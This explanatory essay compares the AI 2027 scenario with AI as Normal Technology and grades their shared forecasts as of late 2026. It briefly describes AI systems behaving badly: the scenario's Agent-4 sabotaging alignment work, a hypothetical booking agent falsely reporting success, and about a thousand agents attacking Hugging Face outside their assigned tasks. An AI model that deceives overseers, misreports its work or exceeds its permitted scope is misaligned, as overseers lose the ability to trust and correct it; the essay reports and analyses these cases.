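# What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on, and where they still differ

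## Who wrote the joint statement, and what does each group believe?

In April 2025 two groups of researchers published opposing accounts of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. *AI 2027*, released by the AI Futures Project on 3 April, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, by December 2027, outperform the best humans at every intellectual task. On 15 April the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that take decades to arrive.

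Seven months later, members of both groups wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the magazine *Asterisk* published on 12 November 2025. It lists eleven points on which they agree, though they keep their opposed forecasts for the longer run. The signatories are Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, on the other.

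### AI 2027: from automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Kokotajlo, its director, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. The project's *About Us* page credits these three and Romeo Dean, a Harvard graduate student, with the content. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and said its goal was predictive accuracy.

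The main driver of the story is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a modest real example: an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Humans still ran that process. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that IFP, a US policy institute, reads as claiming that full automation of AI research is close. If AI research becomes fully automated and each improvement speeds up the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability.

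The AI Futures Project put numbers on this by tracking the pace of research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It used a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods as opposed to more computing power. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so with AI assistance OpenBrain does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. At that point, its AI systems can solve well-specified programming problems but lose track of what they are doing on long tasks.

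In March 2027 OpenBrain obtains a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, which the team equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times human speed. The multiplier reaches only 4, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and the system is still weak at what the team calls research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain therefore has its automated coders build training environments for research taste. By June the multiplier is 10, but overall progress is only about five times faster than normal, because roughly half of AI progress comes from computing power and OpenBrain's supply of that grows at the usual rate.

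Automated coding leads to automated research. By September 2027, a single copy of Agent-4 does better AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at essentially every task, arrives in December. Chess programs already have that kind of lead over grandmasters, and a superintelligence would have it in engineering, politics and everything else that takes thought.

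The AI 2027 team dated each milestone by estimating how long human researchers alone would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time to account for the speed-up it expected from AI. It thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was plausible. It later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later.

The danger in AI 2027 comes from a failure of alignment, which means training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. OpenBrain's specification for its models includes honesty, but the training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the drives that scored best, such as finishing tasks and advancing AI research. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive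 who wants profit and tolerates regulation. When researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control. The team thinks slowing down is the better choice, but it offers neither ending as a plan.

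### AI as Normal Technology: from methods to adoption

Narayanan leads a Princeton University team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, and he and Kapoor previously wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as a tool they can keep control of, and that its effects will depend on institutions as much as on the technology. A normal technology in this sense can still have major effects, as electricity did. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes what they consider the median outcome. It gives no probabilities for that outcome and does not cover military AI.

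AI as Normal Technology centres on a sequence of steps, each with a limit on how fast it can happen. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Developers turn these methods into applications, which are products that do a particular job. People and firms then decide to adopt the applications. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads through an economy, often changing organisations, habits and laws.

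Self-driving cars and a tool for predicting sepsis show how slow it can be to turn a method into a working application. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a road are dangerous, so developers could expand each round of real-world driving only cautiously. The sepsis tool, built by the health-records company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that signal can't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis.

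The standard example of diffusion is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

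This chain is why they place both benefits and risks at deployment. A model can help or harm people only after someone has built it into a product and someone else has used it, and organisations, regulators and individual users can shape what happens at each of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that society need not worry so much about how fast capabilities improve. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, arguing that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, though they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the most important adopter is the AI company itself, which can use a new model for its own research without waiting for a customer or a regulator.

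The essay also rejects the usual conception of superintelligence. Its authors doubt that intelligence fits on a single scale, and they care more about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but worry that capable systems will acquire power and people will then lose control of them. To keep systems from acquiring power, they would audit and monitor them and restrict what they can access. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they focus on making sure that a powerful one is aligned.

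Both groups have since kept their positions. In a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework remains correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

### How the opponents came to write together

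The two sides had been arguing in public for months. Kokotajlo had debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, and Lifland had debated Kapoor. In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply that attacks six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, among them that AI will spread slowly and that the concept of superintelligence is close to meaningless. The reply uses "we" to mean the team, but Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to Scott Alexander. Its tone is sharp, but it describes them as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents" and lists policies that both camps already favoured, including transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor were friendly in return, but they felt that the reply mostly failed to engage with their arguments, and they declined to answer it point by point. Neither Alexander nor Dean signed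 the joint statement.

The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Larsen and Kapoor attended, as did Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine-learning security. Kapoor and colleagues say the participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the group together and wrote a first draft based on his conversations with the others at CSET, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. The others then rewrote it several times until they were satisfied it represented their views.

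CSET published an account of the workshop in January 2026. Toner and colleagues, including Larsen, describe a closed-door meeting of a day and a half on the automation of AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They thank Carlini and Kapoor for their part in the discussion and say in a note that the joint statement grew out of it. They put more emphasis than the signatories do on a split between participants who expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and those who expected an earlier plateau, and they doubt that new evidence will easily settle the matter. The two accounts are compatible, since people can agree about the next three years and disagree about how far automation will eventually go. But the account of the failed search rests on the signatories' recollection.

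### The eleven points

Much of the statement depends on the term strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the signatories describe as "humans in the cloud". They mean AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, so that it can do virtually everything people can, as well or better, and do it faster and more cheaply. A company could give such a system a remote employee's job, and it would learn new duties as the job changed, much as a good employee would.

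The signatories divide their list after the fifth point, where they turn from predictions to what people should do.

| Type | No. | What both groups accept |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology |
| Prediction | 2 | Strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be one |
| Prediction | 3 | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) |
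| Prediction | 4 | AI may still fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade |
| Prediction | 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet |
| Principle or policy | 6 | Alignment remains an unsolved problem |
| Principle or policy | 7 | AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems |
| Principle or policy | 8 | Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial |
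| Principle or policy | 9 | Governments must build the capacity to follow and understand the AI industry |
| Principle or policy | 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good |
| Principle or policy | 11 | A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one |

The signatories did not try to combine their two forecasts in the list. Two months before it appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that anyone who mixes the two worldviews risks ending up with an inconsistent one. Points 1 and 2 are both conditional on strong AGI, so each group can accept them without changing its view on when strong AGI will arrive, or on whether a company could build it in a laboratory at all, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

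The joint statement does not mention licences for developing powerful AI, limits on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify), export controls on AI chips, or slowing AI development down. Both groups have written about such policies and disagree about them. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. The AI Futures Project replied that nonproliferation would reduce both near-term and long-term risks, and gave the example of a treaty under which the United States and China both slow down.

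## What do both groups expect before 2030, and how have those expectations fared?

The first five of the eleven points are forecasts, and the signatories are much more confident in some than in others. In the text that Asterisk published, they "all expect" some things, call others merely possible, and write of others that "none of us would be that surprised" to see them. If something they expect doesn't happen, that counts against their forecast. Saying they wouldn't be surprised by something means only that they think the chance isn't tiny, and two people can agree on that even if one puts the chance at 20% and the other at 90%. Much of the common ground is agreement of this weaker kind.

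About a year after publication, in early December 2026, the forecasts stood as follows.

| Forecast | How firmly the signatories put it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a normal technology until strong AGI | Flatly, with a "probably" about jobs | Held so far in software jobs; failed on how long AI can work alone |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Flatly, but only if strong AGI arrives | Open |
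| 3. Most existing benchmarks will saturate | "Likely" soon; "possible" by 2027 or 2028 for a named list | Held early for ARC-AGI-3; open for the full list |
| 4. AI may still fail at mundane tasks in 2029 | They would not be "that surprised" | Open |
| 4. AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Flatly | Failed in mathematics |
| 4. Strong AGI will not arrive before 2029 | "Probably", and for the AI 2027 authors "only barely" | Open, but the AI 2027 side has moved away from it |
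| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | "Will" in the heading, "could" in the text | Open |

### Normal until strong AGI

Point 1 rests on an argument about bottlenecks. When AI can do one part of a job well enough, the signatories think the people who did that part will probably be able to move to another. Similarly, they expect AI to speed up research only moderately, because once it takes over one step, another step will limit the whole process. Until strong AGI exists, they expect AI to serve mostly as a tool that can't work alone for long periods. Industries would hand over tasks slowly, as they came to trust the systems and built new workflows around them.

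In a footnote, the AI 2027 team adds that they think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it spends a long time matching top people in most jobs but not yet in nearly all. So if AI drastically changed the economy in 2028 without reaching strong AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to count that against point 1, while the AI 2027 team could fairly reply that they had allowed for it.

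Software engineering offers the best test so far, because AI now writes so much of the code. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayanan agrees that many companies and teams have reached that stage. He says that a year earlier people hoped or feared this would make software output explode and engineers obsolete, but neither happened. Teams release new versions moderately faster, it remains unclear whether users are better off, and companies are still discovering problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. As in point 1, he explains that people hand over whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to write down.

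Narayanan is arguing for one side, and he concedes that one precedent guarantees nothing. But Kokotajlo gave the senators a similar description of the same workplace, saying that humans today are like managers to AI employees. He and Narayanan disagree about how long that arrangement will last.

The claim that AI could not work alone for long has done much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had in use by the summer of 2026, finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved a famous open problem in mathematics. A group of about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Kokotajlo testified that they knew the attack fell outside their assigned tasks. The signatories never defined "long periods" in hours, so someone could still defend the claim, but that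 would be odd when AI agents have organised in such numbers to do something nobody asked for, which tools don't do.

The expectation about research is also in doubt. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the speed-up. Whether a doubling counts as a dramatic acceleration is partly a matter of judgment, but it is more than the AI 2027 team expected by now.

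### Strong AGI soon would not be normal

Both groups accept point 2 almost by definition. In point 1, people can move on to tasks that AI can't yet do. Strong AGI would rule this out, because it would also be better than people at taking up new tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor attach a condition to the word "developed" because they regard AGI of any kind as a joint property of a system and its environment, which nobody can establish in a laboratory. In their view, a company could not reach AGI by training ever larger language models. It would have to deploy systems, learn from their failures and try again, which would limit the pace of progress. If strong AGI arrives within ten years, they accept that their framework will have failed or lost its use. The framework might survive a slower arrival, though they consider that too far off to plan for. AI 2027 treats today's systems as early signs of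 strong AGI and considers its arrival within the decade more likely than not. Point 2 is useful because Narayanan and Kapoor have named in advance an outcome that would count against them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and thinks the model likely marks the onset of AGI, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words in that headline. But OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work, while the signatories require virtually everything, as well as learning and adaptation at the level of top people. Astra does not meet the signatories' definition, as it still fails more than a quarter of the tasks in one of OpenAI's own tests of computer use. Two months after the launch, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues still treated AI of that breadth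 as yet to come.

Strong AGI has probably not arrived, so point 2 remains untested. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's description has to reconcile point 2 with the fact that software teams still need their engineers.

### Benchmarks

The signatories say that AI has saturated a benchmark when it matches or exceeds expert humans across all the tasks in it. They all believe that most existing benchmarks will go this way in the next few years. For a specific list they are more careful, and write only that it is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. The list covers every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which were leading models in 2025. They name several:

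- MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of academic questions, the latter very hard ones;
- SWE-Bench, in which a system fixes real faults in software;
- RE-Bench and MLE-Bench, which test machine-learning research and engineering;
- Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs done through a computer's command line;
- ARC-AGI in its first three versions, made up of puzzles unlike anything in the training data.

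They add that a single system might manage all this without special tuning for each test. They disagree about how much anyone could learn about real work from a saturated benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, whatever the benchmark scores.

ARC-AGI gives the clearest result. Its third version appeared in March 2026, four months after the joint statement, so the signatories made their forecast before the test had fully launched. The test puts a system into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what matters, and plan. Humans can solve every game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

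ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider adapter keeps the model's own earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran the model with several settings for how much reasoning it does, and published the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
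|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

When the model has only its notes, higher reasoning effort improves its performance and lowers the cost, because it finishes games in fewer moves. When it can keep its reasoning, the level of effort makes little difference.

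Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software. OpenAI had argued the other side in July, after the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels on OpenAI's. OpenAI argued that agents do best when they can remember what they have done, which human players can do. But if each company uses its own adapter, the test partly measures the adapter, which makes it harder to compare models from different companies. The joint statement's forecast concerns AI systems, which include their software, so the higher score is the right one to use for it.

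Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves very little room for improvement, and it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The signatories had the best humans in mind, and the median tester is not an expert. But the score is high enough to count as saturation, so on this benchmark their forecast came true before the start of the period they gave.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have also risen sharply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winning entry scored 91.25%, against 24.03% for last year's winner, and that four teams passed 85%. These were entries in a contest devoted to the benchmark, so they are weaker evidence for the idea that one general system would do well at everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* supports that idea better. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 result, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics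 problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test.

Evidence for the other benchmarks on the list points the same way but is less complete. Evaluators have moved on to newer versions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models on HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks. OpenAI lists results for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Test makers usually release a new version when the top models all score near the maximum on the old one. But the existence of a new version doesn't show how models scored on the old one, and the signatories set a stricter standard than a high score. They expected that if a human expert and an AI answered any question from the benchmark and were graded under the same rules, the AI would do better. Whether that expectation is met for SWE-Bench, RE-Bench,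 MLE-Bench and the others depends on that comparison, and the signatories allowed until 2028 for it.

If anything, the shared forecast looks too cautious, and calling saturation "possible" by 2028 was a safe bet. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had expected even slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

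### Everyday tasks

Point 4 has the most tentative wording. The signatories think AI systems will probably still regularly fail at things people find fairly simple. For example, none of them would be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They feel much the same about shopping online, filing taxes and scheduling meetings.

Their main reason is the long tail of errors. A system can do well on average but occasionally behave far worse than any person would. A human travel agent may choose a flight that leaves too early, but won't accidentally send a customer to London. An AI agent might get distracted by something on the website, fail to book anything, and then report that it had finished. If it did this to one customer in a hundred and served the rest perfectly, its average would be excellent, but it would still be too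 unreliable for the job. Models that reason before they act make fewer such mistakes, but the signatories don't expect reasoning to eliminate them. They think AI will be reliable enough to be useful where a person can check the work, but may not be usable even in 2029 in settings that demand near-certainty.

AI 2027 expects someone to fix these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while AI as Normal Technology expects that it will likely take much longer.

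AI has since become much better at using computers. OpenAI advertises Astra as able to fill in online forms and organise a calendar, and shows it looking for a paediatrician, arranging an appointment at a US motor-vehicle office and filling in a Form 1040, the main American income-tax return. The tax return is close to an item on the signatories' list. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on a computer through the same screens people use, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

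The newer model was almost twice as fast and failed somewhat less often, but it still failed more than one task in four. OSWorld tasks are harder than booking a flight, so that failure rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would get a booking wrong, and an average couldn't settle the question anyway. A demonstration shows only that an agent can do the errand once. To test the signatories' claim properly, someone would have to give an agent the same ordinary errand hundreds of times, on live websites that change, and count how often it made a mistake no travel agent would make and how often it then claimed success.

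It is not yet clear whether this expectation was right, and it may never be. If AI can book flights flawlessly by 2028, the signatories will not have been wrong, because they said only that they would not be very surprised if it couldn't. Their stronger claim, that regular failures at simple tasks will "probably" continue, is the better one to judge them by.

### New science

Under point 4, the signatories wrote without any such qualification that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". Results in mathematics already contradict this prediction.

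By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. It says that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any single line is removed, some collection of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. In November 2026, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relayed news of a proof made with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

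There are two ways to defend the original line. The first is to argue that mathematics is not science in the sense the signatories meant, because it needs no experiments. People and computers can also verify mathematical work, and the signatories had said that AI would be most useful in fields where this is possible. The second is to stress the word "independently", since people chose these famous problems and decided that they were worth solving. Narayanan would probably choose the second defence. He says his own studies of agents doing open-ended research show limits in creativity and judgement, though he allows that AI could overcome them in the near future.

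Both defences narrow the claim considerably. A reader in November 2025 would not have guessed that a forecast about "new science" allowed for a proof that mathematicians had sought for half a century. The fairest judgment is that the forecast failed in mathematics more than two years before its date, but remains open for experimental science and for research in which the system picks its own questions.

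### When the AI 2027 authors expect strong AGI

The signatories also agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things. Narayanan and Kapoor could easily agree to this because they don't expect strong AGI any time soon. The AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely", because the dates by which they each gave strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving were just late enough.

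Those medians have moved a lot. Some of the later figures concern narrower kinds of AI, which the AI Futures Project defines by what a company would do with them:

- An *automated coder* exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
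- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest match to strong AGI.

| Date of forecast | What it concerns | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI, median | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI, median | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI, median | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
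| August 2026 | Automated coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 | – |
| September 2026 | Automated AI research | About 50% by end of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | – |

In the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues also give a team-wide range of 35% to 65% for the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a longer record. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, fell to 2027 by the end of 2022, and moved later from early 2025. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 after he corrected errors in the team's forecasting model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were somewhat behind the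 scenario. Both signed the joint statement when their forecasts were close to the latest they had been in over a year. If Carlini had circulated his draft in early 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028, Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

The forecasts reversed direction within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. New data had persuaded Kokotajlo that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle, from three years of work to one.

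In August the team tried another method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the part above 1 at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder, the easiest of these milestones, at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. His overall median, which also drew on other methods and a more elaborate model, was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

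In September, Kokotajlo gave the Senate a figure of about a 50% chance that AI would carry out the whole process of AI research and development by the end of 2028. Strong AGI is a different milestone, because a system could do everything an AI laboratory does and still be unable to run a hospital ward or win over a jury. Kokotajlo expects strong AGI to follow soon after, because automated researchers would quickly build the remaining capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why the gap should be short, so they would infer little about strong AGI from a forecast of automated AI research.

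In November, the AI Futures Project published a revised forecast titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters think one will likely arrive in 2027. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They checked the new date with several rough methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending what employees report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to versions that match METR's figure, gives February 2027.

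The main evidence for this revision is one organisation's estimate for one company. The team published in a hurry, warned of possible errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why its earlier model had been wrong. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report just before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also suspects that people are catching up with evidence they should have acted on months ago. Narayanan saw no sign, in a chart that Anthropic had released of its own automation, that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence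 was close. In July he had argued that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The AI 2027 team's grades of its own predictions provide a second kind of evidence, which depends less on a single report. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace described in the scenario. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. At a steady 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The team was nearly right about how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones, predicting six months when the actual gap was about seven. It was wrong to expect the Chinese state to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and wrong about how quickly the public would come to care about AI. The team was grading its own work, but its predictions were specific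 and published beforehand. The grades support the conclusion that the scenario is running months late, which is more modest than the conclusion the November post draws from METR's report.

Since August, the team has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, which makes its recent dates look earlier than they otherwise would. Before that, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for a government slowing AI down, and some did while others did not. The new dates therefore assume that nobody intervenes, while the medians in the joint statement had no consistent assumption about intervention.

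Even so, by November 2026 at least some of the people who had made the shared forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 no longer believed it. A forecaster who gives strong AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 can't also hold that view. One who gives it 35% might, but only just, because the chance of it arriving during 2028 has to be added. Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their view, and the forecast could still prove correct.

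### At least as big as the internet

Point 5 is the vaguest of the five, as the signatories admit. They compare the task with predicting in 1990 what the internet would do to society. Someone who tried would have got some things right but missed whole categories of change. The heading says AI *will* be at least as big a deal, but in the text they claim only that it *could* be as transformative, and they give no date or measure.

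Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology. They think it could eventually automate most of today's cognitive work, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution, but that people would still have plenty to do, including controlling AI and deciding how to use it. They expect adoption to limit how quickly this happens. AI 2027 expects AI to be comparable to the internet only briefly before it becomes more important than any earlier technology.

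A fair test would measure how much people use AI at work and what results they get. The August 2024 figures showed wide but infrequent use, which fits a slow start, but they are early. In software, where use is now close to universal in many teams, Narayanan finds only moderate gains. Software is only one profession, and a favourable one for AI, because programmers adopted it early and can test what it produces.

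AI prices are falling faster than working habits are changing. In November 2026, less than three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis found that a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched Astra on its general index at about 15% of the cost per task. Adoption should jump if cost is the main thing holding firms back, but cheaper models will make less difference if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the obstacle is the slow work of changing how an organisation runs.

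According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold every year for several years, and the team expects growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. But revenue measures how much customers buy, and they can buy a lot of AI before getting much out of it, as happened with electric motors. Either group would therefore have predicted fast-growing sales.

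## Why do they still expect different futures?

Fast-growing sales and most of what has happened since the joint statement fit either forecast, because the two groups disagree mainly about a later stage, when AI can do nearly all the work of AI research. They have three cruxes about that stage, which are points where changing your mind would change your conclusion. They disagree about whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, whether automated research escapes the bottlenecks that slow research now, and how much benchmark scores overstate AI's ability to do useful work.

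### Can a company build strong AGI in a laboratory?

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. On that view, a model that beats every lawyer on a legal test hasn't yet shown that it can practise law, because practice also depends on clients, judges, confidential files and rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Its developer would have to put it to work to find out. In a passage of their essay that the AI Futures Project quotes in its 2025 reply, they also describe a limit on AI that has to go beyond existing human knowledge. Such AI would probably have to run experiments on people or organisations to learn something new about medicine or economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let anyone scale up these experiments quickly.

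The AI Futures Project answers that these limits depend on data efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. A teenager can learn to drive with a few months of occasional practice, sometimes in twenty hours or less, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed can't reflect a fixed limit. The team sees no reason why AI should remain less data-efficient than people, or stop improving once it catches up. It also notes that ChatGPT was having a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how data-efficient a system would have to be to learn something useful from them.

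Driving is a good example against any fixed speed limit on learning, though a teenager starts lessons with some sixteen years of experience in seeing, moving and dealing with other people. But learning from less data can't shorten every feedback loop. A better learner might need fewer patients in a drug trial, but each patient would still take months to respond. Conversations with ChatGPT mostly record what people asked, and much less often how things turned out. The AI Futures Project's argument is therefore stronger where collecting examples slows learning than where waiting for results does.

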